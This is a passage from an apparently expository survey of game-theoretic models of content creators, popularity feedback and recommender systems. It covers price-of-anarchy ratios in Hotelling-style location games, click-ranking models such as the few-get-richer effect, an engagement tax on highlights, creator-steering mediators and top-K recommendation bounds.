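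With θ = 1, the ratios are:

| Popularity weight a | Neutral creators | Pessimists, best equilibrium | Pessimists, worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.167 | 1.167 | 1.167 |
| 0.137 | 1.153 | 1.075 | 1.159 |
| 0.25 | 1.143 | 1.032 | 1.164 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.333 |
| close to 1 | no equilibrium | 1 | 1.75 |

The worst-case ratio for pessimists reaches its minimum, about 1.159, at a = 0.137. Here too, the ratio falls at first because the total grows. The loss itself is 1/8 + a²/4 up to a = 1/4 and a/2 + a²/4 beyond that, so it rises throughout. The best-case ratio also rises and falls, climbing from its low point at a = 1/4 to about 1.05 and then dropping to 1 at a = 1/2.

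### How the ratio depends on θ

All of these figures are for θ = 1, where θ is the value of having something to read or watch and 1 is the lowest value the model allows. A higher θ makes both creators more attractive by the same amount, so no user switches and no creator moves. But it raises welfare equally in equilibrium and at the optimum, which brings the ratio closer to 1. For neutral creators at a = 1/2, the ratio is (θ + 1/4)/θ, which is 1.25 when θ is 1, 1.125 when θ is 2 and 1.025 when θ is 10.

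The value of *a* that minimizes the worst-case ratio also depends on θ. It is 0.137 when θ is 1, 0.066 when θ is 2 and 0.013 when θ is 10, so it would be a mistake to read 0.137 as a healthy amount of popularity feedback.

Traffic models have the same problem. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) considers drivers who must all use one access road before choosing between two routes. Lengthening the access road adds the same delay to every trip and doesn't affect which route drivers choose. But as the road gets longer, the ratio of total travel time in equilibrium to the lowest possible total approaches 1. An analyst could therefore make the same road network look more efficient by counting more of the access road as part of it.

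Their remedy is to measure each person's gain over the point at which that person would stay at home. If using no platform is worth zero to a user, Fournier and Schröder's ratio already does this, and θ is not arbitrary because it is what users would lose if they had nothing to read. But the ratio then combines how much users value having the platform with how well creators' positions suit them. On a platform that people would badly miss, it will be close to 1 however poorly those positions suit the audience. Comparing two platforms by this ratio would require an estimate of θ for each.

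The loss itself, such as the 1/8 for neutral creators when *a* is below 1/4, doesn't depend on θ. It is measured in lengths of the line, so interpreting it still requires a judgement about how much it matters to a user when content is the full length of the line away from what they want.

### If popularity only brings exposure

In the model so far, users enjoy popularity for its own sake. On a ranked feed, a popular creator may instead win more users because the feed shows their posts more often. If so, *a* still affects who follows whom, but users gain nothing from the size of the audience they join. Experiments can help show which explanation is closer to the truth.

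*Playing the Wrong Game* (2014) is a precedent for this kind of accounting. It studies drivers who act on distorted costs, such as a cautious driver who plans for more traffic than they expect. Its "biased price of anarchy" compares the true cost of the resulting equilibrium with that of the best possible outcome.

Welfare in the popularity model can also be measured by mismatch cost instead of total utility. The calculations below are not in Fournier and Schröder's paper. The audience divides as before and creators choose the same positions, so the equilibria stay the same. The optimal cost is now 1/8 for every *a*, with creators at 1/4 and 3/4 and the audience split evenly, and θ no longer matters.

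Neutral creators at the centre impose a mismatch cost of 1/4, twice the optimum, for every *a* up to 1/2. Tipping doesn't change this, because both creators are in the same place and users are equally well off following either. When *a* is above 1/4, the outcome in which everyone follows one central creator is therefore the best possible if users enjoy popularity, but has twice the minimum mismatch cost if they don't.

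The worst-case bound of (1 + a²)/4 on the mismatch cost applies here unchanged, so the worst equilibrium has a mismatch cost 2(1 + a²) times the optimum. For *a* up to 1/2, the best equilibrium is the widest symmetric pair, whose mismatch cost is 2(1 − 2a + 2a²) times the optimum. For *a* ≥ 1/2, the optimal pair of positions is itself an equilibrium.

| Popularity weight a | Neutral creators | Pessimists, best equilibrium | Pessimists, worst equilibrium |
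|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.125 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| close to 1 | no equilibrium | 1 | 4 |

These numbers look much larger than the earlier ones, partly because they are ratios of distances alone, without the θ that made the earlier ratios smaller. The better comparison is with the classic game. Fournier and Scarsini show in *Location Games on Networks* (2016) that its price of anarchy on a line never exceeds 2 for any number of creators, though it can be higher on a star-shaped network. In theory, then, popularity that works through exposure can do more harm than competition over distance alone.

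At a = 1/2, the equilibria range from the optimum, with creators at 1/4 and 3/4, to both creators at 1/4, where the mismatch cost is 5/16. The second equilibrium is fragile because it depends on an even split between identical creators. Once the audience tips to one of them, the mismatch cost is still 5/16, but the other has no audience to lose by moving. That creator's best safe move is to a point just beyond 3/4, which wins almost half of the audience and lowers the mismatch cost to about 1/8, very close to the optimum.

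More generally, if *a* is at most 1/2 and we ignore divisions of the audience that a small disturbance would upset, the audience loses no more than twice as much in any pessimistic equilibrium as it does at the optimum.

When *a* is above 1/2, some bad equilibria last. Suppose *a* is 3/4 and everyone follows a creator at 1/4. A rival with no audience can't find a safe position, because nowhere on the line is more than 3/4 away from the established creator. The established creator already has the whole audience, so has no reason to move towards the centre. Users on the right remain badly served, and the mismatch cost is 2.5 times the optimum. As *a* approaches 1, the established creator can be almost at the end of the line, and the cost approaches four times the optimum.

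If users enjoy popularity, the same lock-in reduces welfare only slightly, because the pleasure of a shared audience makes up for most of the distance. With θ = 1 and *a* = 3/4, welfare is 1.5 at the optimum and 1.4375 when everyone follows the creator at 1/4, a ratio of 1.04.

Under the exposure account, weakening popularity feedback does not always help users. If creators are neutral, reducing *a* from 1/2 to zero changes nothing, because they meet at the centre either way. If they are pessimists, the same reduction could make users worse off, because the fear of losing everything can keep creators at 1/4 and 3/4 when *a* = 1/2, while without popularity feedback both would go to the centre. Users benefit most clearly when *a* falls from above 1/2 to below it, because a newcomer can then win some of the audience wherever the established creator stands.

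### When users prefer crowded places

In the mall-effect model of Anshelevich and colleagues, a user's cost is the distance to a place divided by the number of sellers there. If there are k sellers in total, a group of n sellers in the middle of a stretch of length n/k serves users who are on average n/(4k) away. Dividing by n gives an average cost of 1/(4k), whatever n is. Any arrangement that gives each group a stretch in proportion to its size therefore has the same cost, and Anshelevich and colleagues prove that no arrangement has a lower one.

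One such arrangement, with all k sellers at the centre, is also an equilibrium, because a seller who leaves can attract at most 1/k of the users, the share they already had. The price of stability is therefore 1, whereas in the classic game it is 2 for four sellers.

The price of anarchy is harder to determine. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that it is at most 225/64, or about 3.5, by multiplying two bounds. For the first, any seller can join any other group, so in equilibrium no seller has more than twice as many users as another. This limits the cost to 9/4 of the optimum if each group's users form one unbroken stretch around it.

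But some users pass a small group near them to reach a larger one further away, so the larger group also serves a detached stretch of users on the far side of the smaller one. Anshelevich and colleagues call this stretch a "bubble" and show that in equilibrium it is at most a quarter as long as the territory of the smaller group next to it. Allowing for bubbles multiplies the bound by another 25/16.

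The true figure may be much lower than 3.5. The worst equilibrium that Anshelevich and colleagues construct has four sellers in two pairs, at 7/32 and 25/32, and is worse than the optimum by a factor of only 65/64. They don't establish whether an equilibrium can do serious harm in this model.

The price of stability of 1 depends on users benefiting from the number of sellers at a location. This is reasonable for a shoe shopper, who can compare several shops in one trip. It is less obvious for someone watching videos, who may see a crowded subject more often without wanting fifty creators to choose from. If the crowd attracts users but doesn't benefit them, only distance counts, as in the exposure account above. The average distance is 1/4 with ten sellers at the centre and 1/20 with five evenly spaced pairs. Both arrangements are equilibria with a cost of 1/40 in the model, although users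 travel five times as far in the first.

Adding more creators solves this problem in the classic game, but not in the mall-effect model. There, a thousand creators can all stay at the centre in equilibrium, and the average user is still a quarter of the line away from what they want.

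## Models in which the ranking itself feeds popularity

Under the exposure account, the popularity weight *a* represented the whole process by which a feed favours popular creators. Other models represent that process click by click. Users in these models tend to click whatever is near the top of a list, and their clicks set the order that the next user sees. The users have no taste for popularity itself. Creators' positions are fixed, so the models show which positions a ranking favours but not which ones creators would choose.

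### Why three sources can beat seventeen

Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, divide M items into two classes, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sources. Users arrive one at a time, see the items in order of clicks so far, and click one. Some users want only left-leaning sources, an equal number want only right-leaning ones, and the rest are indifferent. A user's chance of clicking an item is proportional to

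β^(M − r) × (the user's preference for the item's class) / (number of items in that class)

Here r is the item's rank, with 1 at the top, and β is a number above 1 that measures position bias, which is users' tendency to click items higher in a list regardless of content. Moving up one place multiplies an item's weight by β. The preference is 1 or 0 for partisans and 1/2 for indifferent users. Because of the division at the end, an indifferent user who ignored rank would choose a left-leaning source half the time, whether there were 3 such sources or 17.

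Suppose 3 of 20 sources are left-leaning, and one of them is ranked just below a right-leaning source. An indifferent user gives the left-leaning source a weight of 1/3 and the right-leaning one a weight of β/17, leaving out the factors they share. If β is below 17/3, the left-leaning source gets more clicks despite its lower rank and eventually overtakes it. This repeats until all three left-leaning sources are at the top. In general, a class of M₁ items out of M rises to the top if the other class has more than β times as many items, that is, if M₁ < M/(1 + β).

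If every user is indifferent and β is 1.1, the three left-leaning sources get 70% of all clicks. If there were instead seventeen left-leaning sources and three right-leaning ones, the left-leaning sources would rank below the right-leaning ones and get only 30% of clicks between them.

The theorem compares two lists that differ only in the size of one class. If that class has fewer than M/(1 + β) items in the first list and more than βM/(1 + β) in the second, it eventually gets more total clicks in the first list. The proof requires a large number of users and a small enough share of partisans. A large share of partisans can be a problem when position bias is strong, because a left-leaning source ranked at the bottom loses even left-leaning users to the left-leaning sources at the top.

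Germano and colleagues also simulated the first 100 users under looser assumptions. The effect persisted when partisans sometimes clicked on the other class, and even when seven times as many users preferred the larger class. It grew stronger when more users were indifferent.

Under the theorem, a class can gain items without losing traffic. In the example with only indifferent users, the left-leaning class's long-run share rises slightly, from 69% with one source to 72% with nine, and then drops to 28% with eleven. The long-run share depends mainly on whether the class is the smaller one. The simulations, however, show a steady decline as a class gains items, probably because a few items starting at the bottom can climb faster than many.

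This affects the paper's warning that banning some "alternative" news sources could increase the total traffic of those that remain. In the same example, banning six of eleven alternative sources on a list of 20 would raise the alternative sources' combined long-run share from 28% to 66%. But if the list started with nine, banning six would lower that share from 72% to 65%.

When the two classes are close in size, the list can settle into more than one order. With 20 items and β = 1.5, this can happen if a class has between 8 and 12 items. Within a class, any order can persist because the items differ only in rank. Early clicks determine which item comes first, and at β = 1.22 the first of 17 sources gets about 24 times as many clicks as the last. Individual creators can therefore have many stable outcomes even when the two classes have only one.

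### Cats and dogs

Germano and colleagues tested the effect on 786 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants first said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither. They then saw a vertical list of 20 buttons, each leading to a picture of a cat or a dog, and chose one picture to rate. Only three or four buttons fitted on the screen at once, and the buttons for dog pictures started at the bottom of the list.

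Eight groups of about 100 people took part. Four groups saw the buttons in order of clicks so far, and their sets of 20 pictures included 17, 12, 8 or 3 dogs. The other four saw the same sets in a fixed order.

| Share of clicks going to dogs | 17 dogs | 12 dogs | 8 dogs | 3 dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 44% | 37% | 40% | 27% |
| Order set by clicks | 53% | 69% | 76% | 71% |
| Model's prediction for order set by clicks | 47% | 60% | 67% | 75% |

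Three dogs drew far fewer clicks than seventeen when the order was fixed, but more when clicks set the order. Eight dogs drew even more clicks than three, but 64 of the 99 people in that group were dog people, compared with 56 of 101 in the three-dog group. The predictions in the last row correct for this by assuming the same mix of people in every group. They use parameters fitted to the experiment, including a β of 1.22.

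Each group produced only one history of clicks, and early choices affected all the later ones. The comparison between three and seventeen dogs therefore rests on two histories, not on 197 independent choices. The large gaps between the fixed and changing lists, especially with three dogs, are more convincing than the exact order of the four shares.

The experiment also does not settle how indifferent people choose, since only 15% of participants said they were neither cat nor dog people. The paper's introduction describes indifferent users as clicking purely by rank, but its formula has them weigh the two classes equally and then divide that weight among the items. If they went by rank alone, and partisans never crossed over, three sources could beat seventeen only if the top three places attracted more than half of indifferent users' clicks, which requires a β of about 1.26 or more. At 1.22,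 the top three places attract 46%, and seventeen sources would do slightly better than three.

### When an early lead lasts

An earlier model in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) produces a similar result, called the advantage of the fewer. Users search for the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. They like websites that agree with their own hunch and websites that give the mainstream answer. Each website has a popularity score based on past clicks, and a user's chance of clicking it is proportional to that score times its appeal to the user.

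Suppose there are 21 websites, the mainstream answer is correct and everyone knows which answer is mainstream. Users' hunches are right 55% of the time, and users give a weight of 0.33 to agreement with their hunch and 0.67 to the mainstream answer. If the websites appeared in random order, those with the wrong answer would get 15% of clicks in total, however many there were, as long as they remained a minority. With popularity scores, a single wrong website ends up with 39% of clicks. Two get 30% between them, three get 17%, and four get nothing in the long run, because none attracts enough clicks to keep its score from falling. Each extra website in the minority therefore reduces the group's total, which does not happen in the long run in the few-get-richer model.

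Germano and Sobbrio then raise the popularity score to a power α, which controls how strongly users respond to it. When α is 0, rank has no effect and the advantage disappears. When α is between 0 and 1, websites with the same answer end up with equal traffic whatever their starting scores. When α is 1, the ratio between their scores never changes. When α is above 1, an early lead grows, so there can be several final outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the starting order.

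This resembles tipping in Fournier and Schröder's game, but the condition is different. For two websites with the same answer, it occurs only if doubling the popularity score more than doubles the chance of a click. If users respond less strongly, popularity feedback can still favour one answer over another, but it doesn't turn small chance differences into lasting leads.

### What scarcity would mean for creators

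The advantage of belonging to a small class suggests that creators have an incentive to switch to the smaller side, which these models don't include. In the example with 3 left-leaning and 17 right-leaning sources, indifferent users and β = 1.1, a left-leaning source gets 23% of clicks on average and a right-leaning one gets 1.8%. A right-leaning creator who switched sides would be one of four left-leaning sources sharing 70% of the clicks, an average of nearly 18% each.

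Much of this gain would exist without any ranking, since each class would get half of the clicks. The three left-leaning sources would average 17% of clicks each and the seventeen others 3%, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Popularity ranking raises the ratio to about 13 to 1. If creators could switch classes freely and expected to get their new class's average, they would keep switching until the classes were about equal in size. This inference goes beyond the papers, but it suggests that ranking by clicks can work against the clustering that the two-creator location game predicts.

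Switching would be less attractive if a creator had to start again at the bottom of the list. Germano and Sobbrio expect free entry to have a limited effect for this reason, and because mainstream websites risk their reputations if they publish dubious claims. The incentive to switch also depends on users seeking out each class regardless of how many creators serve it. That is plausible for a political side or a favourite sport, but a subject can also have few creators because few people want it.

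### When likes count for more than clicks

The models so far count every click equally. In *Ranking for engagement* (2026), Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio let a platform give extra weight to likes and shares, which they call highlights. Users and news items have positions on a line, and the positions of each follow a bell curve centred on the truth. Before clicking, users can see only which side of the centre an item is on, and most prefer their own side. After clicking, they may highlight the item if it lies within half a standard deviation of their view.

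The model assumes that people with extreme views are more likely to highlight. In its simplest version, the probability that a user ever highlights is zero at the centre, 39% one standard deviation away and 86% two standard deviations away. A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further η. If μ(y) is the chance that a click on an item at position y leads to a highlight, each click on that item adds 1 + η·μ(y) to its popularity on average.

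The table shows this for an example in which users and items are equally spread out and three-quarters of clicks would go to the user's own side if rank had no effect.

| Item's distance from the truth, in standard deviations | Highlights per 100 clicks | Popularity per click, η = 0 | Popularity per click, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 1 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1 | 1.73 |
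| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.09 |

Items near the truth suit many users, but those users seldom highlight anything. Very extreme items suit users who highlight a lot, but there are hardly any such users. Moderately extreme items therefore do best, with a peak at about 1.2 standard deviations on either side.

Items with a higher 1 + η·μ(y) rank higher on average and so get more clicks. Germano and colleagues derive this by assuming that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity. They support this assumption with simulations but don't prove it in general. They then prove that, if items are no more spread out than users, a higher η increases total engagement, the average distance between the truth and what people read (which they call misinformation), and the gap between what the two sides read (which they call polarisation).

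In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. The click rule as printed could raise misinformation by only about a fifth, because it makes the top item less than twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. The simulations therefore seem to use a stronger position bias, and the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

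Even the direction of the effect depends on who highlights. If users are equally likely to highlight items regardless of their views, items near the truth benefit, because most users are there. In this version, raising η from 0 to 100 lowered misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3. Germano and colleagues think that the first version fits politics and the second fits subjects such as sport and entertainment. They cite data on more than 10 million US Facebook users, in which shares of political news came disproportionately from the two extremes, but shares of lighter content did not.

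Creators are fixed in this model too, so where they might move is an inference from its formula, not a result of the model. In the example above, a creator seeking clicks would leave the centre for one of the two peaks. Others could join them there without competing more directly, because users can't tell items on the same side apart before clicking. The likely result would be two clusters, rather than the single cluster of the classic two-creator game or an even spread. If everyone were equally likely to highlight, the peaks would be only half a standard deviation from the centre.

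### Separate rankings for each side

With personalisation, the platform ranks items separately for users on the left and on the right. Each side's ranking gives full weight to that side's clicks and highlights and a weight of 1 − λ to those from the other side. Everyone therefore sees the same ranking when λ is 0, and each side's ranking depends only on its own behaviour when λ is 1.

Increasing λ raises engagement, because users see more items that they are willing to highlight. It also raises polarisation, whether or not extreme users highlight more often. Misinformation hardly changes, because left-leaning users swap right-leaning items for left-leaning ones that are about equally far from the truth, and right-leaning users do the reverse.

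This change helps users by the standard of the location game. Suppose a user one unit to the right of the truth reads an item one unit to the right of it instead of one unit to the left. The item is just as far from the truth, but its distance from the user's view falls from two units to zero. Personalisation therefore reduces the mismatch cost but increases polarisation.

The better measure depends on the subject. Germano and Sobbrio make a similar distinction in their search-engine model. When everyone is looking for the same correct answer, personalisation can prevent one group from benefiting from another group's better choices. When people want different things, such as where to have dinner, personalisation may well help.

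### The welfare index and the engagement tax

To compare a platform's interests with society's, Germano and colleagues use the index

W = ψ × engagement − (1 − ψ) × misinformation × polarisation

where ψ is between 0 and 1. When ψ is close to 1, the index mostly reflects the platform's interest in engagement, although they note that it can also include the enjoyment that users get from engaging. When ψ is close to 0, the index mostly reflects the harm from misinformation and polarisation.

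If extreme users highlight more and ψ is near 0, W is highest with no personalisation and almost no extra weight on highlights. If ψ is near 1 instead, W is highest with as much of both as possible. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, a high η is best in both cases, and only the best level of personalisation differs. The results cover only values of ψ near 0 or 1, so they don't show which ranking is best for someone who cares substantially about both sides.

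The index multiplies misinformation by polarisation. If both sides read the same false stories, polarisation is zero, so the index shows no harm despite the misinformation. The index also doesn't measure how well content suits each user, so it can't be compared with the price of anarchy in the earlier sections.

Germano and colleagues propose an engagement tax, under which the platform pays τ for each highlight and so maximizes engagement − τ × highlights. They argue that a higher tax would lead the platform to choose a lower η, without a regulator having to judge which posts are true or dictate how the ranking works.

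In their model, however, the tax works as an on-off switch. Engagement is the number of clicks plus the number of highlights, and each user clicks exactly once. With N users and H highlights, the platform's objective is therefore

N + H − τH = N + (1 − τ)H

If τ is below 1, the platform gains from every extra highlight and wants η as high as possible. If τ is above 1, every highlight costs more than it brings in, so the platform sets η to zero. For η to fall gradually as τ rises, the objective would have to include something else, such as diminishing returns to highlights or advertisers' dislike of misinformation. Germano and colleagues mention advertisers' preferences as a possible influence but leave them out of the model.

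They also worry that a taxed platform might turn to personalisation to recover lost engagement, and that regulators would then have to control both. In the model, this can't happen when τ is above 1, because personalisation also produces more highlights and the platform would want as few as possible.

A uniform tax would also discourage highlights on subjects where they help users find good content. Germano and colleagues therefore suggest that the tax could target areas such as politics and health, or the kinds of engagement most linked to polarisation. A regulator would then have to decide which posts count as political, but would still not have to judge whether they are true.

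## Models with many creators and a recommender

In the ranking models above, clicks reorder the list but creators never change what they make. Most game-theoretic work on recommenders instead lets creators choose what to make, but assumes that the recommender already knows what each user likes and ignores an item's past clicks. The models in this section have no popularity feedback, so a small lead in audience can't grow by itself. They show what happens to Hotelling's results when there are many creators, many subjects and a platform that decides who sees what.

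### Recommenders that steer creators

If creators' positions are fixed, sending each user to the nearest creator is best for users. But when two creators can choose their positions, this rule drives both to the centre. Ben-Porat and colleagues therefore design a "mediator", a recommender that sometimes sends users to a more distant creator to change where creators want to be.

Their rule starts from the positions that minimise mismatch cost, such as 1/4 and 3/4 for two creators. It sends users between two neighbouring positions to the nearest creator outside that stretch, so a creator who moves into the stretch loses the users there. If the creator at 1/4 moves to 0.3 while the other stays at 3/4, ordinary matching would raise the mover's share to 52.5%. Under the rule, nearly everyone between 1/4 and 3/4 goes to the rival, and the mover keeps about 25%.

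With three or more creators, the best positions are the only pure equilibrium. The classic game has no pure equilibrium with three creators, so in that case the rule creates one as well as reducing the mismatch to 1/12.

Two creators are harder to steer because both choosing 1/4 is also an equilibrium. A creator who moves to 3/4 still gets half of the users. The mismatch cost is then 5/16, higher than the 1/4 without a mediator. The platform can remove this equilibrium with a tie-breaker that favours one named creator when both choose the same position, but this treats the creators unequally.

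Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that no even-handed rule can avoid the problem. In any equilibrium under such a rule, each of the two creators gets half of the users, because either could copy the other's position and split the users equally. The best reply to a creator's position therefore earns only half, so copying that position is also a best reply, and both creators taking that position is also an equilibrium.

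The rule can do harm when creators are not at the positions it was designed for. Suppose one creator is at the centre and the other is at the right-hand end. The rule sends everyone in the middle half of the line to the creator at the end instead of the central one, which raises the mismatch cost from 3/16 to 3/8. Ben-Porat and colleagues call the largest possible increase the intervention cost, and for this rule with two creators it is 3/16. A cruder mediator, which sends users only to creators at their assigned positions, has an intervention cost of 1/4. With ten creators, the figures are about 0.16 for the limited rule and at least 0.43 for the crude one.

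These results assume that users' tastes are evenly spread. For uneven tastes, a second rule takes users who lie between two target positions and sends them at random to the nearest creator on the left or right of that stretch. With three or more creators, this rule has exactly one equilibrium, but the randomness gives users worse matches even in that equilibrium. If tastes are in fact even, the mismatch with n creators is (2n − 1)/n times the minimum, almost as bad as in the worst classic equilibrium.

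Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, propose a recommender that may show the user nothing. Each item satisfies a user to a degree between 0 and 1. For each user, the recommender draws a random number in that range and picks at random among the items that satisfy the user at least that much. If there are none, it shows nothing. The resulting recommendation probabilities follow the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing a joint gain according to each participant's contribution.

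With this "Shapley mediator", a pure equilibrium always exists, and creators reach one if they keep making changes that raise their own exposure. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that a recommender can't guarantee a pure equilibrium if it always shows something and meets a few fairness conditions, such as giving equally satisfying items the same chance of being shown and the most satisfying item the highest chance.

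In one example, two creators compete for three users. The first creator has a single item, which gives the users satisfaction of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The second can publish either item A, which gives them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, or item B, which gives them 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. If the platform always shows each user the best match, A wins two users and B wins only one, so the second creator publishes A. Total satisfaction is then 2, whereas B would have made it 2.6. Under the Shapley mediator, B gets 1.6 expected displays and A only 0.7, so the creator publishes B. Total satisfaction rises to 2.145, but it stays below 2.6 because the platform sometimes shows a user the weaker match or nothing.

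This waste can be severe. If the only available item gives users a satisfaction of 0.1, they see it a tenth of the time and get 0.01 on average instead of 0.1. The ratio between these two values grows without limit as the item gets worse. Always showing the best match also has an unlimited worst-case ratio, so the Shapley mediator's advantage is stability. The mediator looks better for advertisements, where users may prefer an empty slot. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz show that in that case users' best possible outcome is at most four times as good as the worst equilibrium, and numerical calculations lower that figure to 1.76.

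### From a line to many dimensions

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) replaces the line with the many-dimensional space that recommenders often use. Each item is a vector, and all item vectors have the same length, so a creator chooses only the direction. An item scores highest with a user when its vector points the same way as the user's.

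In the "exposure game", creators compete for views, and a user's chance of seeing an item is proportional to e^(score/τ). A higher temperature τ makes the recommendations more random. If there are two items, with scores of 1 and 0.8, the first gets 88% of views when τ is 0.1 and 55% when τ is 1.

With two creators, two dimensions, no negative coordinates and τ = 0, the model reduces to Hotelling's game and has a pure equilibrium. If coordinates can be negative or there is a third dimension, a pure equilibrium may not exist. There is always an equilibrium in which creators choose their content at random, which Hron and colleagues suggest interpreting as each creator publishing several kinds of content in fixed proportions.

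Whether creators converge depends heavily on τ. When τ is large, an item's chance of reaching a user is roughly

1/n + (item's score − average score of all items)/(nτ)

When τ is large, recommendations are more random, and a creator's total exposure depends on the item's average score across all users. Every creator then does best by aiming at the average user. When τ is small, users mostly see their best match, so creators settle near particular groups and lean towards the users whom rivals might take. In this model, randomness therefore discourages creators from making niche content, even though platforms often add it to help such content find an audience.

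Hron and colleagues simulated 10 and 100 creators, using film ratings from MovieLens and listening data from LastFM to estimate users' tastes. At τ = 1, the creators gathered at one point, while at lower values they formed several clusters or took individual positions. The creators improved their positions only in small steps, so some may have stopped where a larger change would still have helped them.

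The type of recommender error also matters. Suppose a recommender ignores the scores in a fixed fraction e of cases and picks one of the n creators at random. Each creator's share becomes (1 − e) times the usual share plus e/n, so the same moves are profitable and the equilibria don't change. In the exposure game, however, content that scores just below the best match is more likely to be shown than content that scores far below it, so creators benefit from making content that is an acceptable second choice for many people.

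Hron and colleagues show that even without popularity feedback, one population of users can produce zero, one, several or infinitely many approximate equilibria as the temperature τ changes. At very high temperatures, creators' positions barely affect how many people see them, so having multiple equilibria matters little to them.

### When creators specialise

*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) lets creators choose quality as well as genre. Each item is a vector whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. An item of length q costs q^γ to make, so a higher γ makes cost rise more steeply at high quality. Each user sees the item that scores highest for them, and its creator earns one unit.

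No pure equilibrium exists, because a creator tied with a rival could win all the tied users by improving its content slightly. In equilibrium, creators therefore randomize what they produce, and the question is whether they all stay within one genre.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of users whose taste vectors are at right angles. An item worth v to one group and nothing to the other has length v and costs v^γ. An item worth v to both has length v√2, so it costs 2^(γ/2) times as much and can reach twice as many users. Creators therefore do better with general content when γ is below 2, because the cost less than doubles, and with specialised content when γ is above 2.

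For two groups separated by an angle φ, the general threshold is

γ* = 2/(1 − cos φ)

At 60 degrees, the threshold rises to 4, because one item can more easily please both groups. An equilibrium with a single genre exists below the threshold, while every symmetric equilibrium above it has several genres. The number of creators does not affect this, unlike on Hotelling's line. Specialisation also reduces competition within each genre, which allows creators to make a profit. In a single-genre equilibrium, competition on quality drives their expected profit to zero.

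The single genre is the direction that maximises the product of users' values. This gives some protection to users whom an item would otherwise serve very badly, so the single genre is not necessarily bad for users. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open how much competition reduces welfare.

*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala et al., 2024) studies creators who want engagement rather than views. Engagement is how well an item matches the user who sees it, and the creator earns that amount for each view. The model does not use past clicks.

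Each creator divides a fixed budget of effort among content features. Better matching brings both more views and more engagement per view, so the gains from concentrating on one feature keep increasing. Under conditions that mainly require varied tastes and enough creators, each creator puts the whole budget into a single feature in equilibrium.

If each user cares about only one feature, and the recommender shows items in proportion to how well they match the user, creators split across features in roughly the same proportions as users. With ten creators and an audience of 60 sports fans, 30 news readers and 10 cooking fans, six creators cover sports, three cover news and one covers cooking. Each reaches ten users on average. A sports creator who switched to cooking would share the ten cooking fans with a rival and reach only five on average.

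Acharya and colleagues also used tastes from MovieLens and found that less randomness in the recommender led to more specialisation and higher user satisfaction, but made equilibria harder to find. Their search reached an equilibrium in all 360 runs at temperatures of 0.1 and above, in 342 at 0.01, and in 269 when the recommender always showed the single best match. Equilibria may still exist in the runs where the search failed.

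At high temperatures, these creators all choose the feature with the most total interest, whereas the creators in Hron and colleagues' model all aim at the average user. Both groups maximise an item's average score, but under different constraints. Creators whose feature weights must add up to 1 do best by putting everything into one feature, while those whose feature vector has a fixed length do best with a blend.

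### When users see several items

Hotelling's customers each visit one shop, while people on a feed look at many posts. A simple extension of the classic game, not taken from the papers above, shows how this changes creators' incentives. Suppose each user reads the K nearest items from n creators. If all the creators are at the centre, each reaches K/n of the users. A creator who moves slightly to the right becomes the nearest for almost everyone on that side and the furthest for everyone else, so they reach about half of the users.

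It is therefore an equilibrium for all creators to stay at the centre whenever users read at least half of the available items. For example, three creators can all stay there if everyone reads two items. On a large platform, the number of items each user reads, K, is a tiny fraction of the number available, n, so this effect does little to keep creators at the centre.

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) models a user who picks one item from a list of K. An item's value to a user is its relevance, between 0 and 1, plus a random term for what the recommender can't predict, such as mood. The recommender knows the true relevance and shows the K most relevant items. Each creator's payoff is the satisfaction users get from choosing that creator's item.

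Users can lose a lot even when the recommender makes no mistakes. Suppose K is 1 and n creators choose among one big subject with n fans and n − 1 small subjects with one fan each. All the creators may choose the big subject, where each reaches one fan on average. None gains by moving to a small subject, which also brings one fan. Together they satisfy n users, but they could satisfy 2n − 1 by each covering a different subject. The ratio of the second number to the first approaches 2 as n grows.

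Yao and colleagues prove that the ratio is always below 2 and falls as the list gets longer. Let W be total satisfaction in equilibrium and W* the highest possible. Because creators earn exactly the satisfaction they provide, their earnings add up to W. Let c be the smallest possible ratio between what a creator earns and what that creator adds to users' satisfaction. The proof then takes three steps:

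1. Suppose a creator switches to their part in the best arrangement. They would earn at least c times what their new item adds, and in equilibrium this can't be more than they earn already.
2. Adding up over creators, W is at least c times the sum of what all these switches would add separately.
3. Each new item adds less when there are already more items, so the separate additions sum to at least W* − W.

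It follows that W ≥ c(W* − W), or W*/W ≤ 1 + 1/c.

The ratio c comes from an extreme case in which a user's list is entirely irrelevant until one creator offers a perfect match. If ν measures the size of the random term and L = e^(1/ν), then

c = L/(L + K − 1) × log(L + K − 1) / (log(L + K − 1) − log K)

With one item, c is 1 and the bound is 2. With a longer list, the user might have liked one of the irrelevant items anyway, so the perfect match adds less than its creator earns. This raises c and lowers the bound.

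| Items shown (K) | Bound on the ratio, ν = 0.1 | Bound on the ratio, ν = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| 50 | 1.61 | 1.23 |
| 500 | 1.39 | 1.14 |

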